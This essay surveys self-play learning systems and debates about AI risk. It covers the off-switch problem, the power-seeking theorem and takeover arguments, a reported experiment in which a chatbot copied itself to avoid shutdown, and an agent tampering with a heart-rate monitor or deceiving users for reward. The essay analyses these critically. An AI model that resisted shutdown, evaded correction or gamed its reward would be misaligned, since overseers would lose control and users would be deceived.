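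LeCun and Russell argued about this online after the *Scientific American* article appeared. LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would leave out safeguards. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 for touching the switch reduces the value of disabling it to 0.8, so the robot leaves the switch alone. The robot might still lock the door to keep people away from the switch, which the penalty doesn't cover. LeCun answers that designers can add new terms to the objective when they discover problems of this kind.

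This works if the problems show up while the designers can still correct them. They may not always be able to, because, as Bostrom's list suggests, an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal. A robot that understood its situation might behave well until the designers could no longer interfere, though no game program has been in this position.

LeCun also said that the robot would lose its reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee. Bostrom's paper has a reply to this in a footnote. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources after making them, repeatedly checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less confidence than the one before, but it is still worth doing if the agent loses nothing by checking. The reply depends on that condition. If the first check raises the agent's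 confidence to 99% and the second to 99.99%, a third can add at most 0.01 percentage points, so even a small penalty for using resources would stop the agent from checking again.

*Apocalypse AI* (Shermer, 2017), a sceptical column, mentions another reassuring idea, that a machine which wants anything will be subject to rewards and punishments, including punishments from us for behaving badly. The prospect of punishment would restrain a machine we could punish, but it would give a machine that might escape our control one more reason to try to escape.

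Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the argument furthest in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect training to give a superintelligent machine strange preferences that nobody chose, and they think the machine, without hating anyone, would then use the matter and energy that people need to live. Instrumental convergence supports only part of this. It implies that a machine would have a reason to acquire resources, but whether taking them from people is the best way depends on the machine's abilities, competitors and other options. Bostrom mentions several of these qualifications himself. If an agent's technology makes resources difficult to gather, gathering more may not be worth the effort, and he says that rivals complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

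### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner and colleagues formalized part of this argument. In a small example of the idea, an agent can either let itself be switched off, which leads to one final state, or enter a hall with three doors, each leading to a room it will never leave. Each of the four final states has its own reward, and the agent maximizes long-run reward, so it heads for the state with the highest reward.

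Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is in one of the rooms. The agent should therefore avoid being switched off in three quarters of the assignments, whatever the four rewards are.

Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state s as the average reward that an optimal agent can obtain from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

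Here V* is the value of the state under the best policy, R(s) is the reward of the state itself, and E averages over possible reward functions. If the rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being switched off has a power of 0.5, the average of one reward, and standing in the hall has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three rewards.

According to the general theorem, if the futures available after one action include a copy of all the futures available after another, then the first action is optimal for at least as many rewards. This means that if the rewards of any reward function are rearranged among the states in every possible way, the first action is at least as likely as the second to be optimal in at least half of the rearrangements.

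This supports Bostrom's claim if the environment has finitely many states, the agent always knows which state it is in, the reward depends only on the state, and the agent acts optimally. The results about long-run options, such as the one in the example, also require the agent to discount the future very little.

Turner has since joined the critics of how people use the theorem. The theorem is about optimal policies, which training doesn't produce. As he argued in his essay on reward, training produces whatever policy it happens to reinforce. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to agents that don't act optimally, but it still applies only to agents that are easy to redirect from one outcome to another.

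Designers also don't pick rewards at random. They might give shutdown the highest reward, as six of the assignments do. The count also depends on how we describe the situation. If the world goes on after the agent is switched off, and the reward can depend on which of three things happens next, then shutdown and the hall each lead to three final states, and the agent's preference for the hall can disappear.

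In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found a tendency to preserve its desires and to favour choices that leave more choices later, but no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that this gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

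The theorem is therefore good evidence that self-preservation doesn't require a survival instinct, but poor evidence about how often trained systems will resist being switched off.

### Whether self-play could teach kindness

Steven Byrnes doubts that a machine would learn to care about other agents by training alongside them. He argues that AlphaZero wouldn't learn kindness even if it trained with other agents as well as with copies of itself. A program of that type learns to predict and use others, but Byrnes thinks that caring about them for their own sake would have to come from its reward function. He compares this to brewers, who pay close attention to what their yeast needs because they want to make beer.

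One objection is that AlphaZero plays a zero-sum game, so nobody should expect kindness from it, whereas a program trained on a game with shared interests might learn to take account of what others want. Byrnes replies that AlphaZero hasn't learned hatred or envy either, and that anticipating what others want is different from accommodating it.

The programs for *Overcooked* and Diplomacy fit his view so far. They learned to work with partners because it increased their own scores, and nothing suggests that they would keep helping a partner who had stopped being useful. The program that kept collecting keys it no longer needed raises some doubt. A program trained where helping always raised its score might likewise keep helping where it didn't. This would be a stable habit or even a goal, but the designers couldn't count on it, since further training in which helping lowered the program's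 score would probably weaken it.

Byrnes argues more broadly that future AI will be more like AlphaZero than like today's language models. He says the only known methods for making a program superhuman at Go produce a relentless maximiser. A program can also gain ability by imitating people or following rules that people write, but he expects neither to take it far beyond what people already know. His critics answer that businesses want systems they can predict and steer, and that a maximiser nobody understands would be hard to sell. Byrnes thinks the profits from letting machines act on their own would outweigh these drawbacks.

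AlphaZero shows that relentless maximising can lead to superhuman skill, but not that less tidy tasks require it. Its relentlessness also comes partly from chess, where only the result is rewarded. As Dung notes, current language models first learn from text and then go through reinforcement learning, so they may share some properties with both AlphaZero and models trained only on text.

### Why language models are not a clean test

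Unlike AlphaZero, language models can at least discuss being switched off, so they might seem to provide the missing evidence about survival. In one experiment, a chatbot tried to avoid a shutdown by copying itself to another server. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton concluded from this that chatbots "want to survive like we do."

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that the researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, because nothing else mattered. The chatbot then received a company email saying it was being shut down because the company no longer wanted to pursue that goal. The material also explained how the chatbot could copy itself. When *Quanta*'s writer asked Hinton whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he answered with Bostrom's argument about subgoals, which doesn't involve an instinct.

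The experiment fits that argument, since the chatbot had a goal and needed to keep running to achieve it. But two other explanations also fit. The chatbot may have taken the detailed instructions as a hint about what it was supposed to do. Or it may have continued the story as a human author would, having learned from a lot of fiction in which threatened machines fight back.

A comment published by the newsletter Human Progress argues that models are role-playing when they resist shutdown, because the same models accept it when the wording changes. A reply there grants that today's models have no stable drive for self-preservation but says they don't need one. Sensitivity to wording is strong evidence against a fixed survival instinct but weaker evidence against instrumental reasoning, because a change of wording can also change the goal the model is working towards. A better test would keep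 the wording as similar as possible and change only whether staying on helps with the task.

Even that test wouldn't remove the influence of human writing. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, but a language model trains on many descriptions of people who want to live, win and be admired. Zador and LeCun's point that machines didn't evolve a survival instinct is therefore less reassuring about language models, which learn by imitating people, who did evolve one. Human writing also describes many people being kind to each other, so a language model might learn concern for others even if nobody included it in the reward.

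## From games to open-ended tasks

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human examples because Go provides most of what a learner needs. Every game ends with an undisputed result. A program can easily play millions of games, and the rules never change. It chooses each move from a fixed list of 362 possible actions. Self-play also gives it an opponent that improves as fast as it does.

A doctor has none of these advantages. She may never find out whether another treatment would have worked better, because she can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Nobody could list everything she might do, and her patients don't start with easy illnesses and move on to harder ones as she improves.

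*AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018), an essay, puts Go in the simplest category of AI problems for much the same reasons. It describes the game as deterministic, fully observable, and easy to simulate and score, with the huge number of possible moves as the only real challenge. Some of these properties have turned out to matter less than the essay implies. Ataraxos became superhuman at Stratego even though the game hides most of the pieces, and MuZero succeeded without using the rules in its search. But both programs trained on games that were easy to simulate and had a clear score.

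### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Within days of AlphaGo Zero's publication, people were arguing about what could be learned from Go about other tasks. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) used the program as evidence in Yudkowsky's long-running dispute with the economist Robin Hanson. "Foom" is their word for a sudden rise in one AI system's abilities that leaves everyone else behind. Hanson thought this unlikely because he expected a capable AI to need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts from different companies.

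Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo Zero, which came from a single laboratory, used none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries, yet was stronger and simpler than the versions before it. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any program needing to redesign itself.

He concedes that AlphaGo isn't a general AI and that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play". But he replies that people had the same closed system and still took centuries to learn to play it well. Anyone who expects the real world to slow AI down must therefore assume that the world contains many facts that are hard to learn even for a system that thinks extremely fast. He wants people to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

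The assumption is more plausible than he makes it sound. AlphaGo Zero could learn so quickly because computing was the only thing that took time. A faster computer doesn't shorten a growing season or a five-year drug trial. A fast thinker might need fewer trials, but we can't tell how many fewer from results in Go, where nobody has to wait for the outcome of a move.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Equally simple tools have long made computers superhuman at sorting lists and fitting lines to data, without producing general intelligence. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and he expected a broadly capable AI to do the same. He thought the best evidence would be the actual complexity of systems that can do many different things.

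Language models later provided some of this evidence. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, wrote that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020. They used a simple, standard network and a lot of computing power, and they beat many specialised programs without extra training for the task. This supports Yudkowsky's view that simple designs can achieve a lot. But the models learned their wide range of abilities from human writing, so they don't support his other point, that accumulated human knowledge is dispensable.

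### Diamonds in *Minecraft*

*Minecraft* is a video game in which players gather materials and build things in an endless, randomly generated world. It has no overall score for how well someone plays, so researchers gave their programs the task of finding a diamond. A player starts with nothing and must make a wooden pickaxe to dig stone, a stone pickaxe to dig iron ore, and an iron pickaxe to dig out a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to do this.

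Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, present DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, which they believe was the first program to do this without human examples. It does most of its learning in futures that it imagines:

1. The program plays the game and stores what it observes, what it does and what rewards it gets.
2. A *world model* learns from these records. It compresses each observation into a set of numbers from which it can reconstruct the original, then learns to predict the next set, the reward and whether the game continues.
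3. Starting from a stored situation, an actor network picks an action, the model predicts what follows, and the actor picks again. This goes on for about 15 steps, without the game running.
4. As in the CoinRun program, a critic network estimates the value of each situation. The actor becomes more likely to choose actions that did better than the critic expected.

DreamerV3 uses its model to train a policy, which then chooses each action in the real game without looking ahead. Outside board games, much of the benefit of MuZero's planning also seemed to come from training its policy.

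Fifteen steps is less than a second of *Minecraft*. Anything later has to enter through the critic, so the target for each imagined step combines the imagined rewards with the critic's estimates:

R_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)·v + λ·R_{t+1}]

Here v is the critic's estimate of future return, γ is 0.997 and λ is 0.95. Suppose a step brings no reward, the critic predicts 1, and the return from the rest of the imagined sequence is 3. The target is then 0.997 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 3), or about 2.9.

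The discount also shows why the diamond can't be the only reward. Twenty minutes of play is 24,000 steps, and 0.997 to the power of 24,000 is about 5 × 10⁻³², so at the start of a game a reward that far away is worth practically nothing. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the program gets +1 the first time it obtains each of 12 items, including a log, a crafting table, three kinds of pickaxe, a furnace and finally the diamond.

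This list gives the program human knowledge about how to find a diamond, because it rewards every stage of a route that people had already worked out. It doesn't specify how to make anything, or that some items need several logs. The program can also make a tool with a single action, whereas a human player has to arrange materials in a menu. Blocks break faster than usual too, because a program that picks its actions partly at random would rarely hold a button down for hundreds of steps.

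All ten DreamerV3 training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, while none of the other algorithms the researchers tried found any. DreamerV3 used its standard settings, which also worked on more than 150 other tasks. But even at the end of training, it found a diamond in only 0.4% of its games.

DreamerV3 also needed far more practice than a person. Scientific American (2025) reports that it took around nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, compared with 20–30 minutes for an expert. This understates the difference, because 64 copies of the game ran at once. At 20 steps a second, 100 million steps would take one player about 58 days.

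### Learning from recorded play

A robot can't usually practise for 100 million steps, and running a partly trained one around people may be dangerous. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore required their next program, Dreamer 4, to learn to find diamonds without interacting with the game during training. Training again relied on human examples instead of practice, using 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors.

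Dreamer 4 first learns to predict the recordings. It then learns to imitate the players and to predict the reward for each of 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item. The researchers marked these tasks using events logged in the data. Finally, the program practises inside its model, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation. A similar penalty kept Diplodocus close to human play in Diplomacy, but here it is meant to keep the program's behaviour reasonable.

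| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice in the game itself | 100 million steps | None |
| Recorded human play | None | 2,541 hours |
| Controls | Ready-made crafting actions and faster block breaking | Mouse and keyboard |
| Rewards | 12 milestones | 20 tasks |
| Maximum length of a test game | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Games in which it got a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The two success rates aren't directly comparable because Dreamer 4 had harder controls but twice as much time. During tests, it followed a fixed sequence of tasks leading to the diamond, so people again supplied the overall route.

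Practising in the model helped. Dreamer 4 beat a version of itself that had learned only to imitate, and its advantage was larger for harder items. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of its games. Gemma 3, which had already been trained on a huge amount of text and images, made one in 11% after further training to imitate the same players.

A person playing inside Dreamer 4's model instead of the real game completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model still has obvious defects. Its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes turn into other objects.

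Recordings that include the player's key presses and mouse movements are expensive, while ordinary video is plentiful. Hafner and colleagues therefore gave the model the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours. On two measures of how well it predicted the effects of actions, the model achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement it got with all the actions. They also left out every action from two of the game's three worlds, which look very different from the main one. The model still achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement there. This suggests that a program could learn much of what it needs from video of people doing things, and would need only a small amount of video with recorded actions, at least when the video shows a single game.

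### Mathematics with a proof checker

Mathematics has no opponent and no fixed list of moves, but a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that uses Lean to turn theorem proving into something like a game. Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof uses a network to guide a tree search.

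A state in this game is a list of what is known and what remains to be proved. An action is a *tactic*, a line of text that makes Lean carry out one or more steps, such as simplifying an equation. Each tactic loses the player 1 point, so shorter proofs score higher.

Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which AlphaProof has to prove. AlphaProof gives the resulting state the value of its hardest subgoal rather than the sum of the subgoals' values. Suppose one tactic leaves subgoals that need 2 and 6 more tactics, and another leaves two that need 4 each. Both total 8, but the first state is worth −6 and the second −4. AlphaProof therefore learns to split problems into parts of roughly equal difficulty.

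Random play was a workable start in Go because even a game of random legal moves produces a winner. A random string of characters is almost never a valid tactic, so AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's public library. Starting from human examples makes AlphaProof more like the original AlphaGo than AlphaGo Zero.

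AlphaProof also needed problems to train on. Every game of Go starts from an empty board, and self-play produces all the other positions. Hubert and colleagues note that mathematics has no such starting point, so they used a language model to translate about a million problems written by people into about 80 million formal statements. Many translations were presumably wrong, but this did little harm, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

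After this training, AlphaProof solved 43.7% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, using 12 TPU-hours per problem. For harder problems, it can also train on variants, such as simpler or more general versions. These variants give it practice at a suitable level of difficulty, as an equally strong opponent does in Go. With this extra training, using 500 TPU-days per problem, it solved 58.3%. It was much better at number theory (75.7%) than at combinatorics (20.3%).

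At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. Contestants have nine hours over two days, while each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days on many chips. People had also translated the problems into Lean. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, another language model supplied hundreds of guesses, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

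AlphaProof is the best evidence here that AlphaZero's method works outside board games. It first learned from human proofs, but it improved a great deal by learning from its own attempts. The finished program solved about 30% of the past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each. Earlier versions solved fewer, even with much more search.

Lean provided two of the conditions that games supply, a clear result and practice that takes few resources. It can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. Hubert and colleagues say that Olympiad problems aren't open-ended, and that research also involves inventing new concepts. They leave open how an AI could learn which ideas are interesting or beautiful.

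### Language models that set their own problems

While AlphaProof's problems came from people, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that invents its own. The model writes short computer programs and turns them into puzzles. For a program that doubles a number and adds 1, the model might have to work out the output for 3, find an input that gives 7, or reconstruct the program from examples. Running the program shows whether the answer is right.

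The same model sets the puzzles and solves them, with a separate reward for each role. As a solver, it earns a reward for a correct answer. As a setter, it earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always fails or always succeeds. For example, a puzzle that the solver gets right in one attempt out of eight earns the setter 0.875. This rewards the setter for making puzzles that are hard but solvable, and they can get harder as the solver improves.

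This stage of training started with one trivial program, which returned its input unchanged. On average, the trained model did better on coding and mathematics tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. But only this last stage used no human data. The starting model, Qwen2.5, had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text and code.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model by having it play noughts and crosses, a simplified poker game and a negotiation game against copies of itself. The first version of the paper reported that practice at poker alone improved the model's results in mathematics by 8.6%, although the game contains no mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that habits such as working through cases and weighing probabilities carried over from poker to mathematics.

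Another explanation is that the model had already learned these habits from human writing, and the game only made it use them more often. This is plausible because Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a related Qwen model got considerably better at mathematics even when its rewards were random, and random rewards can't have taught it any mathematics.

### New abilities or better aim

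Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this more directly in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave language models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many attempts, often dozens or hundreds.

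For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.994), while the trained model will solve only the first. Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly make a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce.

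*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for longer training on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some of these tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. Training helped most on tasks where the base model had been weakest.

The test is informative only for numbers of attempts that someone might actually make. A player that makes random legal moves could in principle produce a perfect game of Go, so an untrained network could succeed at any task given unlimited attempts. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero's training clearly produced a new ability, since its random starting network wouldn't have beaten a professional even once in 256 million games.

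AlphaProof's results also point to new abilities, because more search couldn't bring its earlier versions up to the level of the final one. Unlike AlphaProof, the method that Yue and colleagues studied usually rewards complete answers without a tree search to find better ones, and it runs for a much shorter time on far fewer problems. Their finding therefore casts doubt on the reinforcement learning typically used for language models in early 2025, not on reinforcement learning in general.

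### Games without instructions

AlphaZero can practise a game millions of times before anyone tests it. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests what a system can do in a game it has never seen. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games.

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best score by a leading language model was 0.50%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses OpenAI's tools for managing what the model keeps in view. The model was the same in both tests, so much of the higher score depended on software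 that people had built around it.

The test is now evidence that language models can learn the rules and aim of a small game while playing it, which none of the self-play programs in board games can do. Six months earlier, it looked like strong evidence that language models couldn't adapt to anything new.

But GPT-6 Astra starts with human knowledge. A model that has read about many video games may guess that a coloured bar shows the remaining moves. A system that starts with no human examples has a much harder task, as it did in *Montezuma's Revenge*. StochasticGoose, a small network of this kind, won the foundation's 2025 competition on an early version of the test. It learned during play which actions changed the screen, and it scored 12.58%. That version had different games, so the result doesn't show how StochasticGoose would compare with GPT-6 Astra.

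### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argue that AI should now rely much less on human data. In their view, programs such as AlphaZero could discover new strategies, but only in closed problems with a precise reward. Language models can handle a far wider range of tasks, but human data limits how far they can go beyond what people know. Silver and Sutton want to combine the breadth of language models with the ability of programs like AlphaZero to make discoveries.

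In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton propose agents that would act in the world over months or years and learn from what happens. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, which started from a limited number of human proofs and produced vastly more of its own. Lean checks those proofs automatically, but it is hard to find an equivalent outside mathematics. Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on measurable results. An agent that helps someone get fitter might use heart rate, sleep and step count, and one that teaches a language might use exam results. A neural network would choose and combine such measures to suit the user's aim, and the user's satisfaction would help to correct it.

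Steven Byrnes objects to these rewards in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that such systems could become very powerful, which is why their rewards worry him. A sufficiently capable fitness agent could get more reward by tampering with the heart-rate monitor than by helping its user. If its reward depended on the user's satisfaction, it could learn to flatter or deceive the user.

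Silver and Sutton anticipate this concern and answer it much as LeCun answered Russell: people could adjust the reward when they notice signs of harm. Byrnes replies that a capable agent would have a reason to stop them. This assumes that the agent would aim at its reward, which training doesn't guarantee, as the CoinRun program showed. But an agent that aimed at something else would be no easier to trust. Designers can test for such failures in a game, where a mistake does no harm and they can start again.

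The proposal also brings back human input. In Go, the rules define success, but here somebody has to decide that heart rate and sleep are good measures of fitness, and that the user's satisfaction matters too.

In 2026 Silver launched a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build systems that learn from experience instead of human data. Launching it shows that he is confident in the approach, but not that the approach works. Convincing evidence would be a system that started with no human text, practised in a rich environment, and then did useful work its designers hadn't prepared it for.

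Silver and Sutton's proposal leaves open where the experience would come from. Simulated worlds are cheap and safe, and they can run faster than real time, as games of Go can, but Sutton doubts they can be enough. In *The Big World Hypothesis* (2024), he and Khurram Javed argue that in many problems the world is far larger than any agent in it. An agent in such a world can't store the right action for every situation, so it has to rely on approximations and keep adapting them to the part of the world it is in. Bigger computers don't solve this, because the world also contains other agents with bigger computers. A simulator has the same problem, because it has to fit inside a small part of the world it is meant to represent.

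Sutton's own design, OaK, therefore does its important learning after deployment. AlphaZero can safely stop learning before a match because the rules of chess stay the same. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, but it has to make some of its mistakes in the real world. Hafner and colleagues designed Dreamer 4 to avoid this. A continually learning agent's weights would also keep changing, so a safety test in March would be a less reliable guide to its behavior in June.
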